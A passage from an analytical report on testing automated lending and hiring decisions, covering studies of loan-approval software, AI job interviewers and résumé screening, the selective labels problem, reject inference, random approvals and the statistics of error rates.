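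### Which cases are hard for software

The two car loan studies don't necessarily conflict. The experiment took place in fairly stable years at a lender whose customers often defaulted, while Khoei's main results come from customers with good credit during a crisis. In the experiment, the software had a smaller advantage with borrowers who had good credit, so it isn't surprising that Khoei found no difference before the pandemic.

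In Khoei's comparison of lenders, the fully automated ones did worst with borrowers who had low credit scores, the same group with which the software had its largest lead in the experiment. The same kind of applicant may therefore be a good case for software one year and a bad one the next, and a lender can't tell from the credit score alone which cases need a person.

Some applications are hard to judge because many of the recorded facts conflict. A borrower might have a past bankruptcy, a steady job, a large loan and an old car. In normal times software has an advantage with these applications because it can weigh all the facts the same way every time. Others are hard because the past is no longer a good guide, as when a restaurant worker with an excellent record applied for a loan in April 2020. Someone who follows the news may judge these better than a model trained on earlier years.

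Other applications are hard because the file is wrong or incomplete. Khoei describes how car lenders send an application to an analyst when its details don't match, and the analyst may phone the dealer to resolve the discrepancy. Neither study measured how well this works, but the case for using a person is much stronger when that person can get new information than when an officer only rereads the credit file, which the software already has.

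This suggests that the bakery's lender should treat its two kinds of referral differently. It has good reason to keep sending officers the files with conflicting documents. Sending them every applicant in the middle band of risk is harder to justify, and the lender should test whether its officers improve those decisions.

The car lender's software dates from 2012, and a newer model might outperform human underwriters by a wider margin in normal times, but there may not be much room for improvement. When Jansen and colleagues combined three types of model, including a neural network, and trained them on more than 15 years of the lender's loans, the combined model scored only 0.71 at ranking borrowers by risk, where guessing would score 0.5. A language model might take over some of the work of resolving mismatched documents, but no lender appears to have published a randomised comparison of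 one with its underwriters. Any model that learns from past repayments can still go wrong when conditions change.

Lenders have protections against that besides having people read every file. A manager who sees layoffs coming can lower the approval line from 8% to 6% for everyone the same day. Some online lenders to small businesses reduced or stopped lending in March 2020, according to research by Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz that Khoei cites. Lenders can also prepare to correct their models faster. *Model Risk Under CECL* (Canals-Cerda, 2026) uses more than 20 years of car loan data to argue for models that lenders can adapt quickly to a shock. The paper is about forecasting loan losses, but a lender could apply the same idea to approving loans.

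A lender can't easily move underwriting back to people in a crisis if it no longer has enough underwriters. Khoei reports that the automated share of loans fell by only 2.6 percentage points after the pandemic began, and suggests that lenders couldn't find and train underwriters fast enough to reduce it further.

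## Hiring software tested against recruiters

The car lender could judge both its underwriters and its software by profit. Hiring has no agreed measure of success, so researchers have to choose a substitute, such as a job offer, a later interviewer's approval, how long the new employee stays, or a supervisor's rating. Software that finds people who interview well may not find good employees. It also matters whether the software collects information about applicants, combines that information into a score, or makes the decision. The largest trial so far automated only the collection of information.

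### The same facts, combined by formula or by judgment

The oldest evidence comes from simple formulas rather than AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions about people with a formula's, and the formula usually did at least as well. His preface to a 1996 reissue, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, says that later studies "tended overwhelmingly" to agree. It cites a review of 136 studies from many fields, published by Grove and colleagues in 2000, in which no more than 5% of the studies favoured the clinician.

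Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, made the same comparison for hiring and university admissions. They pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. In a typical study, assessors judged an applicant overall from test scores, interview ratings and results from practical exercises. The researchers compared that judgment with the result of a formula that added up the same information. The assessors always had all the information the formula used, and sometimes had more.

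The table gives the correlation between each kind of prediction and what happened later. A correlation of 0 means the prediction was useless, and 1 means it was perfect.

| Outcome | Formula | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Kuncel and colleagues describe the first row as an improvement in prediction of more than 50%, but an employer would notice a smaller difference in the people it hires. Suppose a company hires the half of its applicants with the best predictions, and that predictions and performance both follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.44, about 65% of the people it hires would be in the better half of workers, compared with 59% at a correlation of 0.28 and 50% if it chose at random.

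The gap is probably due to inconsistency. Assessors give weight to past achievements for one candidate and to the interview for the next, and shifting the weights this way usually makes their predictions worse. Earlier research found that a formula built from an expert's own past judgments tends to predict better than the expert, because it removes the inconsistency even though it keeps the bias.

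The 0.44 figure may be a little high. The job performance result rests on nine samples, and the biggest gap (0.78 against 0.35) comes from a sample of 35 people. Some studies also chose the formula's weights using the same workers on whom they tested it, which overstates its accuracy. Kuncel and colleagues studied five outcomes, two of them academic, and under their strictest correction for this problem the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five. But five of the nine job performance samples used formulas that gave every score equal weight, so the weights weren't fitted to the workers. The formula was more accurate in all five, by between 0.07 and 0.12. That range seems a safer guide to what an employer could expect than the overall gap of 0.16.

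In these studies people still conducted the interviews and rated the exercises, so the evidence favours having people gather the facts and a formula combine them. The best-known recent trial tested the reverse, with software gathering the facts and people combining them.

### An AI interviewer, with recruiters still deciding

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The jobs pay about $280 to $435 a month. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a group that could choose between the two.

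The AI used the same guide as the recruiters, with up to 14 topics and follow-up questions that depended on the answers. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants who finished the interview then took a test of English and reasoning. In every case, a recruiter reviewed the transcript, the recording and the test results, and decided whether to make an offer. The trial therefore tested automated information gathering and provides little evidence about automated selection.

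| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to eight more employees who lasted a month. In a survey of PSG's recruiters, 48% had predicted that retention would be worse with AI interviews, and only 13% had predicted it would be better.

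The increase in offers is weak evidence by itself, because recruiters may have been more lenient with applicants they hadn't interviewed. They did score the AI's interviews slightly higher, at an average of 2.01 out of 3 compared with 1.90 for their own. But if they had just lowered their standards, a larger share of people with offers should have dropped out before starting work. Instead, about 68% of those who received an offer after an AI interview started work, compared with 65% after a human one.

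The AI interviews led to more hires, and in each group, 82% of those who started work were still there a month later. The firm judges the quality of a hire by whether the person starts and lasts a month. But a month is a short time, even in an industry with very high staff turnover, and someone can last that long and be bad at the job. A later version of the paper, by Jabarian and Henkel (2026), partly answers this worry, since it reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

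Jabarian and Henkel think the AI interviews led to more offers because they gave recruiters more useful information. The AI covered ten or more topics in half of its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. Part of that difference arose because recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early when the applicant didn't seem to meet a requirement, while the AI did so in only about 7%. Recruiters also relied more on the language test, and less on the interview, when the AI had done the interviewing. Any of these changes could have contributed to the increase in offers, but the experiment can't separate their effects because it randomised only who asked the questions.

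The AI had a technical failure in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to keep talking to it. The table includes those applicants, so the AI group did better despite these problems.

The bigger practical problem was the wait for a recruiter. Among people who applied remotely and went on to start a job, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. A recruiter who has just interviewed someone can decide at once, but an AI interview probably joins a queue, since recruiters weren't spending the extra days reading. The AI reached applicants a few hours sooner, but the median time from application to first day was still 22 days, compared with 19 with a human interviewer. An employer that automates interviews but keeps a person on every decision may therefore hire more slowly than before, in a market where good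 applicants apply to several firms at once.

The savings may also be small. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 at Philippine wages, and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03 depending on the vendor. At the top price, the AI never pays for itself. Where wages are high, they estimate that a human interview costs $6.37, and the AI becomes cheaper at any of these prices after a few thousand interviews.

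Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who asked for a person. An employer that lets applicants choose therefore can't judge the AI by comparing applicants who picked it with those who asked for a person.

The trial covers one firm, one country and one kind of job. PSG supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, and Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended. These ties give little reason to doubt the results, because the trial was randomised and the researchers had registered it in advance, but a repeat by people with no connection to an AI interviewing firm would be useful.

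### Recorded interviews

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) tested a website that asks applicants to record answers to fixed questions, rather than an AI that holds a conversation. The researchers ran the experiment from Monash University in Australia. They advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States, received 3,296 applications, and randomly assigned what each applicant had to do next.

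| Next step | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 85% |
| Live interview on Zoom | 68% |
| Recorded interview | 40% |

For an employer choosing between kinds of interview, the drop from 68% to 40% is more relevant than the usual summary, although the 68% comes from only 94 people. The usual summary, that recorded interviews cut the number of applicants who continue by more than half, unfairly compares an interview with a click.

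AI scoring doesn't seem to have been what put people off. The researchers told some applicants that AI would score their recording and others that people would. Completion was 3 percentage points lower with AI, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking for video instead of audio lowered completion by 6 points. In a separate survey, people with similar skills thought that a recorded interview was less fair than a live one and that the employer had probably invited more of their competitors.

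Weaker applicants were no more likely than stronger ones to drop out of the recorded interview, so even an employer with too many applicants would have little reason to welcome the dropouts. Among applicants whose CVs scored in the top quarter, 40% completed the recorded interview, the same share as among everyone else, while 70% completed the live one. Any gain from better scoring has to make up for the loss of these strong applicants.

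The experiment also had a commercial AI tool and four professional recruiters rate the same interviews, about a thousand of them, against the same criteria. The tool read only the transcripts. It was an older kind of language model than today's chatbots, and its makers had trained it to score interviews using more than 125,000 that experts had rated. About a year later, the researchers looked the applicants up on LinkedIn.

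About 44% of applicants had a new job or role by then. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between an average applicant and one in the top sixth) were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have one. The same difference in recruiters' scores was associated with a 3.9-point increase. When the researchers used both scores together, the AI score kept nearly all of its predictive value and the recruiters' score added less than a point.

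Avery and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the AI predicts success "substantially better" than recruiters. The AI's scores explained about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and the recruiters' scores about 0.6%, so both were poor predictors. The difference between them in the combined analysis also falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI had a clearer lead in predicting who held a senior job title, but the researchers hadn't planned that test in advance, and a senior title may partly reflect a career that was already going well.

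Finding a job is also an imperfect measure of doing one well, because it depends on how hard people look, whom they know and how they come across to employers. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used this interview platform, so a high score from the same tool may have helped some applicants get their new jobs. The score would then have predicted who found work partly because employers were using the tool to choose whom to hire.

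Still, a tool trained to imitate human raters did at least as well as human raters. That fits the older finding that a formula built from an expert's judgments can beat the expert. Such a formula removes inconsistency of the kind the recruiters showed. Their scores for later answers stayed very close to their score for the first (correlations above 0.80, compared with about 0.5 for the AI), possibly because they had made up their minds early. Their scores also drifted during the day. The AI ranked women and some minority groups higher than the recruiters did, and an employer would need to examine such differences separately.

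### Choosing whom to interview

Most hiring software works earlier in the process, sorting résumés to decide who gets an interview. It usually learns from an employer's past choices, so it may copy past prejudices. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that it can avoid this only if those choices were noisy enough. Suppose recruiters usually reject applicants without a degree but sometimes let one through because they are in a good mood. The software can learn from how those few did. If recruiters had rejected every applicant without a degree, it would have no record of how such applicants do.

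In a field experiment by Cowgill, software chose better candidates than human screeners did and gave more interviews to people with unconventional backgrounds, according to the summary in *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025). Jabarian and Henkel cite the same experiment as evidence that letting software overrule people affects whether candidates accept offers and how productive they are at work. Because the software could overrule people, the experiment is closer to a test of automated decisions than the Philippine trial is. It is also one of the few to track people after they were hired. But the software decided only the early screening, and people still interviewed the candidates.

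Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in "Hiring as Exploration", address the missing evidence differently. In a hypothetical example, software expects 10% of applicants from a famous university to earn an offer, based on thousands of past cases, and 8% from a small college, based on only twelve. Ordinary screening software would always prefer the first group, so the company would never learn whether the 8% was right. Their algorithm gives applicants extra credit when its estimate for them is uncertain, so it selects some of the second group for interviews and updates the estimate with the results. Using data from a Fortune 500 company's recruiting for professional services jobs, they found that this approach would select interviewees who were more diverse and more likely to be hired than those selected by the company's own screening.

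That result comes from a simulation with old applications, not a live trial, as Avery and colleagues point out. The researchers had to estimate how applicants would have done in interviews they never had. They also measured an applicant's quality by whether the company would hire that person. Software that scores well on this measure has learned to predict the interviewers' decisions, which saves them time but can't show that those decisions are right.

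Newer trials give recruiters a language model's report as well as the résumé. Aka and colleagues ran two on micro1, an online recruitment platform where two of the four researchers work. In the first, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. Recruiters then drew up shortlists. Some saw only résumés and a résumé score, while others also saw the AI's report. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had seen the reports interviewed everyone shortlisted. The manager passed 46% of the candidates chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it.

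Blinding the manager makes this a better measure than the offers in the Philippine trial, where recruiters knew that an AI had done the interview. But the numbers are small, and the estimated gain of 17.5 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 34. The second trial added the AI interview to an ordinary hiring process with 34,493 applications for one junior engineering job. It estimated a gain of 20 points, with an interval from about −3 to 43. The reports probably helped, but the intervals are too wide to show how much.

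AI interviews might help partly because applicants exaggerate on their résumés. In the second trial, about 21% of those who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill, such as a programming language, in which the AI found no sign of competence. A human expert who checked 60 recordings agreed with 96% of the AI's verdicts on whether a candidate had shown a skill at all.

Passing a final interview may still reflect skill at interviews. Someone who talks fluently about code to an AI will probably do the same with a manager, regardless of how well they code. The trials have no data on work after hiring. Much of the burden also fell on applicants, since about 75% of those invited never completed the AI interview. Aka and colleagues suggest that those who finished were mainly the more motivated. If so, the interview in the second trial partly selected for patience.

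Language models can also screen résumés without an interview, but the published tests mostly measure consistency, and few track applicants after they are hired. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compares a single model reading a résumé with a pair of AI agents, one representing the candidate and the other the employer. The two methods passed similar numbers of applicants but not the same ones, and some choices changed when the researchers repeated the test. Because the résumés were artificial, the researchers could not tell which method chose better.

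### What an employer would still have to test

None of these trials let software make the final job offer and then measured how well the new employees did their jobs. An employer that wants to know whether this would improve its hiring has to run its own comparison. It should choose which outcome to measure before seeing any results, because the choice can change the answer. In the data from Kuncel and colleagues, the formula's lead over human judgment was 0.16 for job performance but only 0.06 for advancement, perhaps because promotions also depend on managers' impressions.

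For a call centre, a sensible main outcome would be something like the share of customers' problems a new employee solves in the first six months, with retention as a second measure. Retention doesn't depend on a recruiter's opinion, which is why researchers have used it to study managers who overrule job tests. Supervisors' ratings would do for jobs without countable results, provided the supervisors don't know how the software scored each person.

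The Philippine trial suggests that a simple formula would be worth testing there. For applicants who came in person, recruiters had an interview score and two test scores, which together accounted for only about 12% of the variation in who received an offer. Some of the remaining variation must have had good reasons, such as whether there was a vacancy near the applicant's home. But recruiters also differed widely in how often they made offers, and the work of Kuncel and colleagues gives little reason to think that departing from the scores improved the result.

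The firm could rank past applicants by the sum of the three scores, select as many from the top as its recruiters made offers to, and look at where the two selections differ. It could check how the people hired by recruiters but not selected by score did, but it would have no results for those selected only by score, because recruiters had rejected them.

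## Finding error rates when rejected applicants are never followed

A recruitment firm can't learn how the people it turned down would have done in the job, and a lender can't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so their records don't show which rejections were mistakes. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an organisation's decisions determine which outcomes (labels) it sees.

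Suppose a lender approves 70 of every 100 applicants, and 5% of those approved default. That makes 3.5 defaults per 100 applicants. The 30 who were refused might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 3.5% to 33.5%. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't narrow the range, because it also adds more refused applicants whose results are unknown.

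The range is wider for lenders that reject a larger share of applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) reports that for 2012, LendingClub, a US online lender, had 337,277 rejected applications and 53,367 completed loans, of which 8,644 defaulted. The default rate was 16% on the loans it made, but across all applicants it could have been anywhere from 2% to 89%.

Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, measured how often its applicants would default by approving 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of those loans went bad, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved in the usual way. Because Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, these rates imply that 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted and 16% to 27% would have repaid.

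Missing outcomes also distort tests of new software, because lenders usually test it on loans they have already made. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, such a test predicted that 1.4% of newly approved borrowers would default, but the true figure was about 21%. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes how the problem can persist from one model to the next, because each model determines whose results the lender sees and therefore what data the next model learns from. If the first model wrongly rejects restaurants, the lender will have no repaid restaurant loans to reveal the mistake.

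### Shadow running

The cheapest first step is shadow running, in which the lender records what the software would have decided while its officers' decisions still take effect. Here are invented results for 1,000 applications:

| | Officers approve | Officers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Software would approve | 620 (22 default) | 80 (unknown) |
| Software would refuse | 80 (13 default) | 220 (unknown) |

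The officers approved 700 people, of whom 35 defaulted, or 5%. The software would also have approved 700, including 80 whom the officers refused. Of the other 620, 22 defaulted, but the lender doesn't know how many of the 80 would have. The software's default rate therefore lies between 3.1% and 14.6%, and is lower than the officers' only if fewer than 13 of the 80 would have defaulted. The lender can make this comparison without knowing how many of the 220 people whom both would refuse would have defaulted, although both may be wrong about some of them.

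The calculation assumes that borrowers would have behaved the same way under the software's terms as under the officers', which is doubtful if the software would charge different interest rates. It also requires the lender to keep the same information about every applicant. *Hidden Tails* reports that LendingClub's public files list the amount requested for rejected applicants, but for borrowers may list a smaller amount that the credit department settled on.

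In the table, officers and software agree on 840 of the 1,000 files. This 84% measures agreement rather than accuracy, since software that copied the officers perfectly would score 100% and repeat all their mistakes. The software can improve on the officers' decisions only in the 160 files where they disagree.

*AI-BAAM* (2025), a paper on credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, comes close to confusing agreement between model and lender with accuracy. Its model, trained on approved borrowers, rated 256 of 264 rejected applicants as high risk and none as low risk. The paper concludes that the rejections rested on "genuine credit risk indicators". The ratings are good evidence that the lender wasn't refusing people at random. But nobody knows how many of the 264 would have repaid. If the lender and the model were both wrong about seasonal businesses, for example, the ratings could look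 the same.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, which is called reject inference. One version, reweighting, gives more weight to approved borrowers whose applications resemble those of refused applicants. If few people of a certain kind got loans, each one who did counts several times in the analysis.

This assumes that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded details. The assumption is reasonable if a fixed scorecard made every decision from those details. It fails if an officer refused the bakery because of roadworks that the file doesn't mention. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by assuming both this and that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval.

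The second assumption can be nearly as troublesome. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank that approved 63.4% of its existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. Under reweighting, one approved borrower had to represent 307 applicants, so a default by that borrower would change the estimate for a whole class of people.

More ambitious methods try to allow for what officers knew but didn't record. The kind Bücker examines needs a fact about applicants that predicts repayment but played no part in approval. Bücker co-wrote an earlier analysis of the German data that used the number of months at the current address. This had almost no effect on approval, but it also had almost no connection with repayment. The analysis estimated that, among applicants with the same recorded details, the odds of approval were 939 times higher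 for those who would repay than for those who wouldn't. Bücker's recalculated range for that number runs from 1.6 to about 630,000, so the data provide very little information about how well the bank was choosing.

Choosing a different variable would rarely help, because a scorecard built to predict default uses any variable that improves the prediction, and those it leaves out are mostly useless for the correction. Bücker also found no suitable variable in LendingClub's 1.8 million applications from 2014. The best hope is a variable that affects risk in a way the scorecard couldn't represent, such as one whose effect rises and then falls.

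Monedo had approved some loans at random, so Kozodoi and colleagues could check how well reject inference works. The table shows some of the methods they used to train new models. A ranking score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the default rate if the lender approved only the safest 20% to 40% of applicants.

| Treatment of refused applicants | Ranking score | Default rate among approved |
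|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Assume they would all default | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by their predicted risk | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Reweight similar borrowers | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| The researchers' own method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Five of the nine methods did worse overall than ignoring the refused applicants. The researchers' own method did best, partly because it leaves out refused applicants who are very unlike any past borrower. Most of the researchers had worked at Monedo. Its approvals were fully automated, so hidden information was probably less of a problem there than at a lender with loan officers.

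Correcting the test brought more benefit than correcting the model. The test correction uses old credit scores to assign each refused applicant a chance of default, simulates outcomes many times, and averages the results. It reduced the typical error in the estimated ranking score from 0.12 to 0.01, and using it to decide how many applicants to approve would raise profit by an estimated 8%. A lender whose old scores are badly wrong would gain less.

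### Comparing lenient and strict officers

Some loan officers approve applicants whom others would refuse, and the resulting loans supply some of the missing outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) develops a way to use such differences among judges who decide whether to release defendants on bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them.

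Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 files to each of two loan officers. The strict officer approves 700 people, and 5% of them default. The lenient one approves 850. The lender then has software rank those 850 by risk and drops the riskiest 150, leaving 700 borrowers whose repayment records it already has. If 4% of those 700 defaulted, the software did better than the strict officer at the same approval rate.

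The comparison depends on the officers receiving similar files, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) relied on the nearly random assignment of judges in their study of bail. If the lenient officer specialises in established businesses, a lower default rate may have nothing to do with the software. The comparison also reflects the lenient officer's judgement, because that officer has already removed 150 people, perhaps for good reasons that appear nowhere in the file. Any defaults this prevented are wrongly credited to the software.

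The method also provides no information about people whom every officer refuses. According to Bücker, nobody who got a LendingClub loan in 2014 had a credit score below 662, and 66% of the rejected applications had scores below that. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest using experts' agreement with each other to fill such gaps. In lending, this would mean treating a person whom every officer would refuse as a likely defaulter. This works if officers are usually right when they all agree, but if they share a prejudice, people will be labeled likely defaulters because of it.

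Once a single model makes every decision, a lender can no longer compare lenient officers with strict ones. It should make these comparisons before it automates, using records from years when its officers disagreed.

### Limiting how wrong the guess can be

A lender can set limits on the default rate of refused applicants instead of guessing a single number. In the opening example, the default rate among all applicants lies between 3.5% and 33.5% if the lender assumes nothing about refused applicants. If the lender assumes that refused applicants would default at between one and four times the rate of approved ones, the range narrows to between 5% and 9.5%.

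Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, develop this idea by applying the limit separately to each group of applicants with the same recorded details. They tested it on 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which led to loans. Some of the missing outcomes belonged to people who had turned down the bank's offer. They compared an ordinary credit score with one that allowed for unfunded applicants being up to twice as likely to default as similar borrowers. If the bank had lent only to the safest third, switching scores would have changed the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

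It's often more useful to ask how many of the refused applicants would have to default to change the conclusion. In the shadow running example, the software loses its advantage if 13 of the 80 disputed applicants, or 16%, would have defaulted. Of the applicants whom both the software and the officers approved, 3.5% defaulted. For the software to lose its advantage, the officers would have to be refusing people who default more than four and a half times as often as the applicants both approved. A lender can then discuss whether its officers are that perceptive, which is easier than agreeing on an exact default rate.

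Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may show whether they repaid. These records can help estimate error rates, but using them means assuming that the other debt is as informative about refused applicants as about approved ones. It may not be, since a refused applicant may have had to accept a smaller loan at a higher rate.

### Approving some rejected applicants at random

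The most reliable remedy is to approve a random few of the people the lender would otherwise refuse, and see what happens. Suppose the lender with the 70% approval rate does this for 300 applicants, earning $600 on each good loan and losing $5,400 on each bad one. If 20% default, the costs are:

- 60 bad loans lose $324,000.
- 240 good loans earn $144,000.
- The net cost is $180,000.

For that money, the lender learns the default rate among refused applicants to within about 4.5 percentage points. This narrows the possible range of the default rate among all applicants from 3.5%–33.5% to about 8.1%–10.9%.

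The lender also finds out that 80% of the people it refuses would have repaid, and that it is turning away about 27% of all applicants who would have repaid. Refusing this group still saves the lender money, because 20% of them would default and at these prices it breaks even at a default rate of 10%.

Even if the average default rate is 20%, some applicants may be worth lending to, most likely those just below the approval line. A trial of 300 loans to applicants with about a 12% chance of default would cost only $36,000, but its margin of error would be 3.7 points, too wide to distinguish 12% from the break-even rate of 10%. The lender would need to make more loans, and it would still learn nothing about people further below the line. As a compromise, it could approve at random one in ten of those just below the line and one in a hundred of the rest, then weight the results to account for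 the different approval rates.

The choice must be random. If officers pick the 300 who seem most deserving, the results will apply only to the kind of applicant the officers favour. The loans should also be of normal size, because a cautious lender that offers $1,000 instead of $10,000 won't learn who can repay the larger amount.

Interviewing rejected applicants costs employers less than hiring them. The algorithm in *Hiring as Exploration* takes a related approach, scoring each person at the upper end of the estimate's margin of error, so the bonus for uncertainty shrinks as evidence about similar people accumulates. This is an efficient way to learn about unfamiliar applicants, but because the selection isn't random, the results can't be averaged to give an error rate for everyone rejected. Life insurers can check for errors more cheaply by putting a random share of automated cases through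 full underwriting and comparing the results at once.

### Early results

Lenders will be tempted to judge the loans early, whichever method they use. The Australian data recorded defaults only within five months, and 2.0% of borrowers had defaulted by then. In the US car loan experiment, a difference in defaults took more than 18 months to appear.

Missed payments show up sooner than defaults, but they can be a misleading guide to which loans will default. The officers might approve more seasonal businesses, which miss a payment in a quiet month and catch up in summer, while the software might approve more people who pay on time for a year and then default when another debt falls due. The software would then look better at six months and worse at three years. Relief programmes can also hide borrowers' difficulties, as they did in the pandemic.

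A lender can test early missed payments as a measure using loans old enough to have finished. It runs the software on the original applications and checks whether missed payments in the first six months predicted default equally well for the loans the software would have approved and those it would have refused. If they didn't, they aren't a fair basis for comparing the software with the officers. The check covers only people who got loans, so applying its result to refused applicants requires another assumption.

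### Is it right to experiment on applicants?

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that high stakes make careful testing essential but also harder. Testing is very hard for bail decisions because releasing defendants at random could endanger other people. This is a strong reason to rely on existing differences between judges instead.

Random approval of loans is easier to defend. Most of the 300 people in the example get money they wanted and repay it, and the lender bears most of the financial loss. But 60 default, which can mean debt collectors and years of poor credit. These borrowers didn't ask to be in an experiment, and the lender had reason to think the loan might go badly for them. Someone has an even stronger complaint if they leave a secure job for one the employer expected them to fail at.

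The lender can reduce the harm from trial loans. It should exclude anyone who plainly can't afford the repayments from the trial, even though it then learns nothing about that group. It should also tell all applicants that it makes a small share of decisions at random for testing. It could write off trial loans that go bad, although borrowers who knew this in advance would have less reason to repay. It shouldn't run a trial too small to affect its policy, because some borrowers would default without the results being used.

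The reverse experiment, refusing good applicants at random, is much harder to justify. It harms people who would have got a loan, and the lender learns nothing about repayment, which it would have seen by lending to them.

Human officers already give different answers to applicants with identical files, depending on which officer reads the file. Any lottery would do the same, and some people will object to it for that reason. But avoiding experiments is not obviously kinder, because a lender that never tests its refusals may keep rejecting the same kinds of good borrowers for years, and none of them will be able to prove that the lender was wrong.

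## How much error evidence each step needs

How much evidence a lender needs about its software's error rate depends on which human check it is about to remove. When a lender leaves the recommendation stage, officers stop reading routine files, so the software has to be good enough on those files. At the default stage, nobody reads the difficult files in time either, so any mistake an officer would have caught takes effect.

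| Move | What the organisation should show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to exception stage | In the score range it will decide, the software does better than the present process, or is cheaper and not worse by more than a fixed margin | Bank supervisors already expect comparisons with outcomes; the score range and margin are reasoning |
| | Its errors there are no more costly | Reasoning |
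| Exception to default stage | An upper limit on the error rate in decisions nobody will review | Standard statistics; the acceptable limit is a judgement |
| | Human review of those decisions improves few of them | Reasoning, prompted by the US car loan experiment |
| | Staff have practised taking the decisions back | Reasoning, prompted by the study of car loans in the pandemic |

An organisation also needs to check whether the errors fall more heavily on one group of applicants, which calls for separate tests.

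### The right files and the right comparison

Software can make fewer errors than loan officers overall but more errors in the range of cases it would take over. In this invented example, a lender has investigated 10,000 files thoroughly enough to know which decisions were wrong.

| | Files | Software's errors | Present process's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files the software would decide | 6,000 | 180 (3%) | 120 (2%) |
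| Files officers would keep | 4,000 | 520 (13%) | 680 (17%) |
| All files | 10,000 | 700 (7%) | 800 (8%) |

A vendor could truthfully say the software makes an eighth fewer errors overall. But automating the 6,000 easy files would add 60 errors, because the software is more accurate than officers only on the files they would keep.

At the recommendation stage, officers already see the software's advice, so the software alone has to be at least as accurate as officers who have that advice. Suppose officers are wrong 8% of the time without advice and 6% of the time with it, and the software alone is wrong 7% of the time. The software makes fewer errors than unaided officers, but a lender whose officers already use it would raise its error rate from 6% to 7% by removing them.

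### What a clean record proves

A life insurer checks 300 automated decisions against fuller medical records and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the software were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The insurer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

The general rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the error rate and *n* is the number of cases checked without finding an error. When *p* is small, it is close to 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no errors. Each error found increases the number of cases needed. To support "below 1%", the insurer needs about 475 cases if it finds one error and about 630 if it finds two.

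The rule assumes that the insurer drew the cases at random from the decisions the software will actually make, and that its checkers notice every error. If they notice only half, 300 clean cases support the claim that the error rate is below 2%. The cases also have to be independent. A broken data feed can spoil every decision made in an afternoon, and 300 good decisions from the week before don't show how likely that is or how the software would perform in a recession.

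Sometimes an organisation needs an estimate of the error rate rather than an upper limit, for example to work out what the errors will cost. If the rate is around 5%, estimating it to within 1 point either way takes

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825 cases

where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Estimating it to within half a point takes four times as many, about 7,300.

### Testing whether software is no worse

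If software is cheaper and faster than loan officers, a lender may only need to know that it isn't much less accurate. An ordinary comparison that finds "no significant difference" doesn't establish this, because a small or noisy study may miss a large difference. The study of Nissan and Volkswagen car loans, for instance, could have missed a pre-pandemic gap of ten percentage points.

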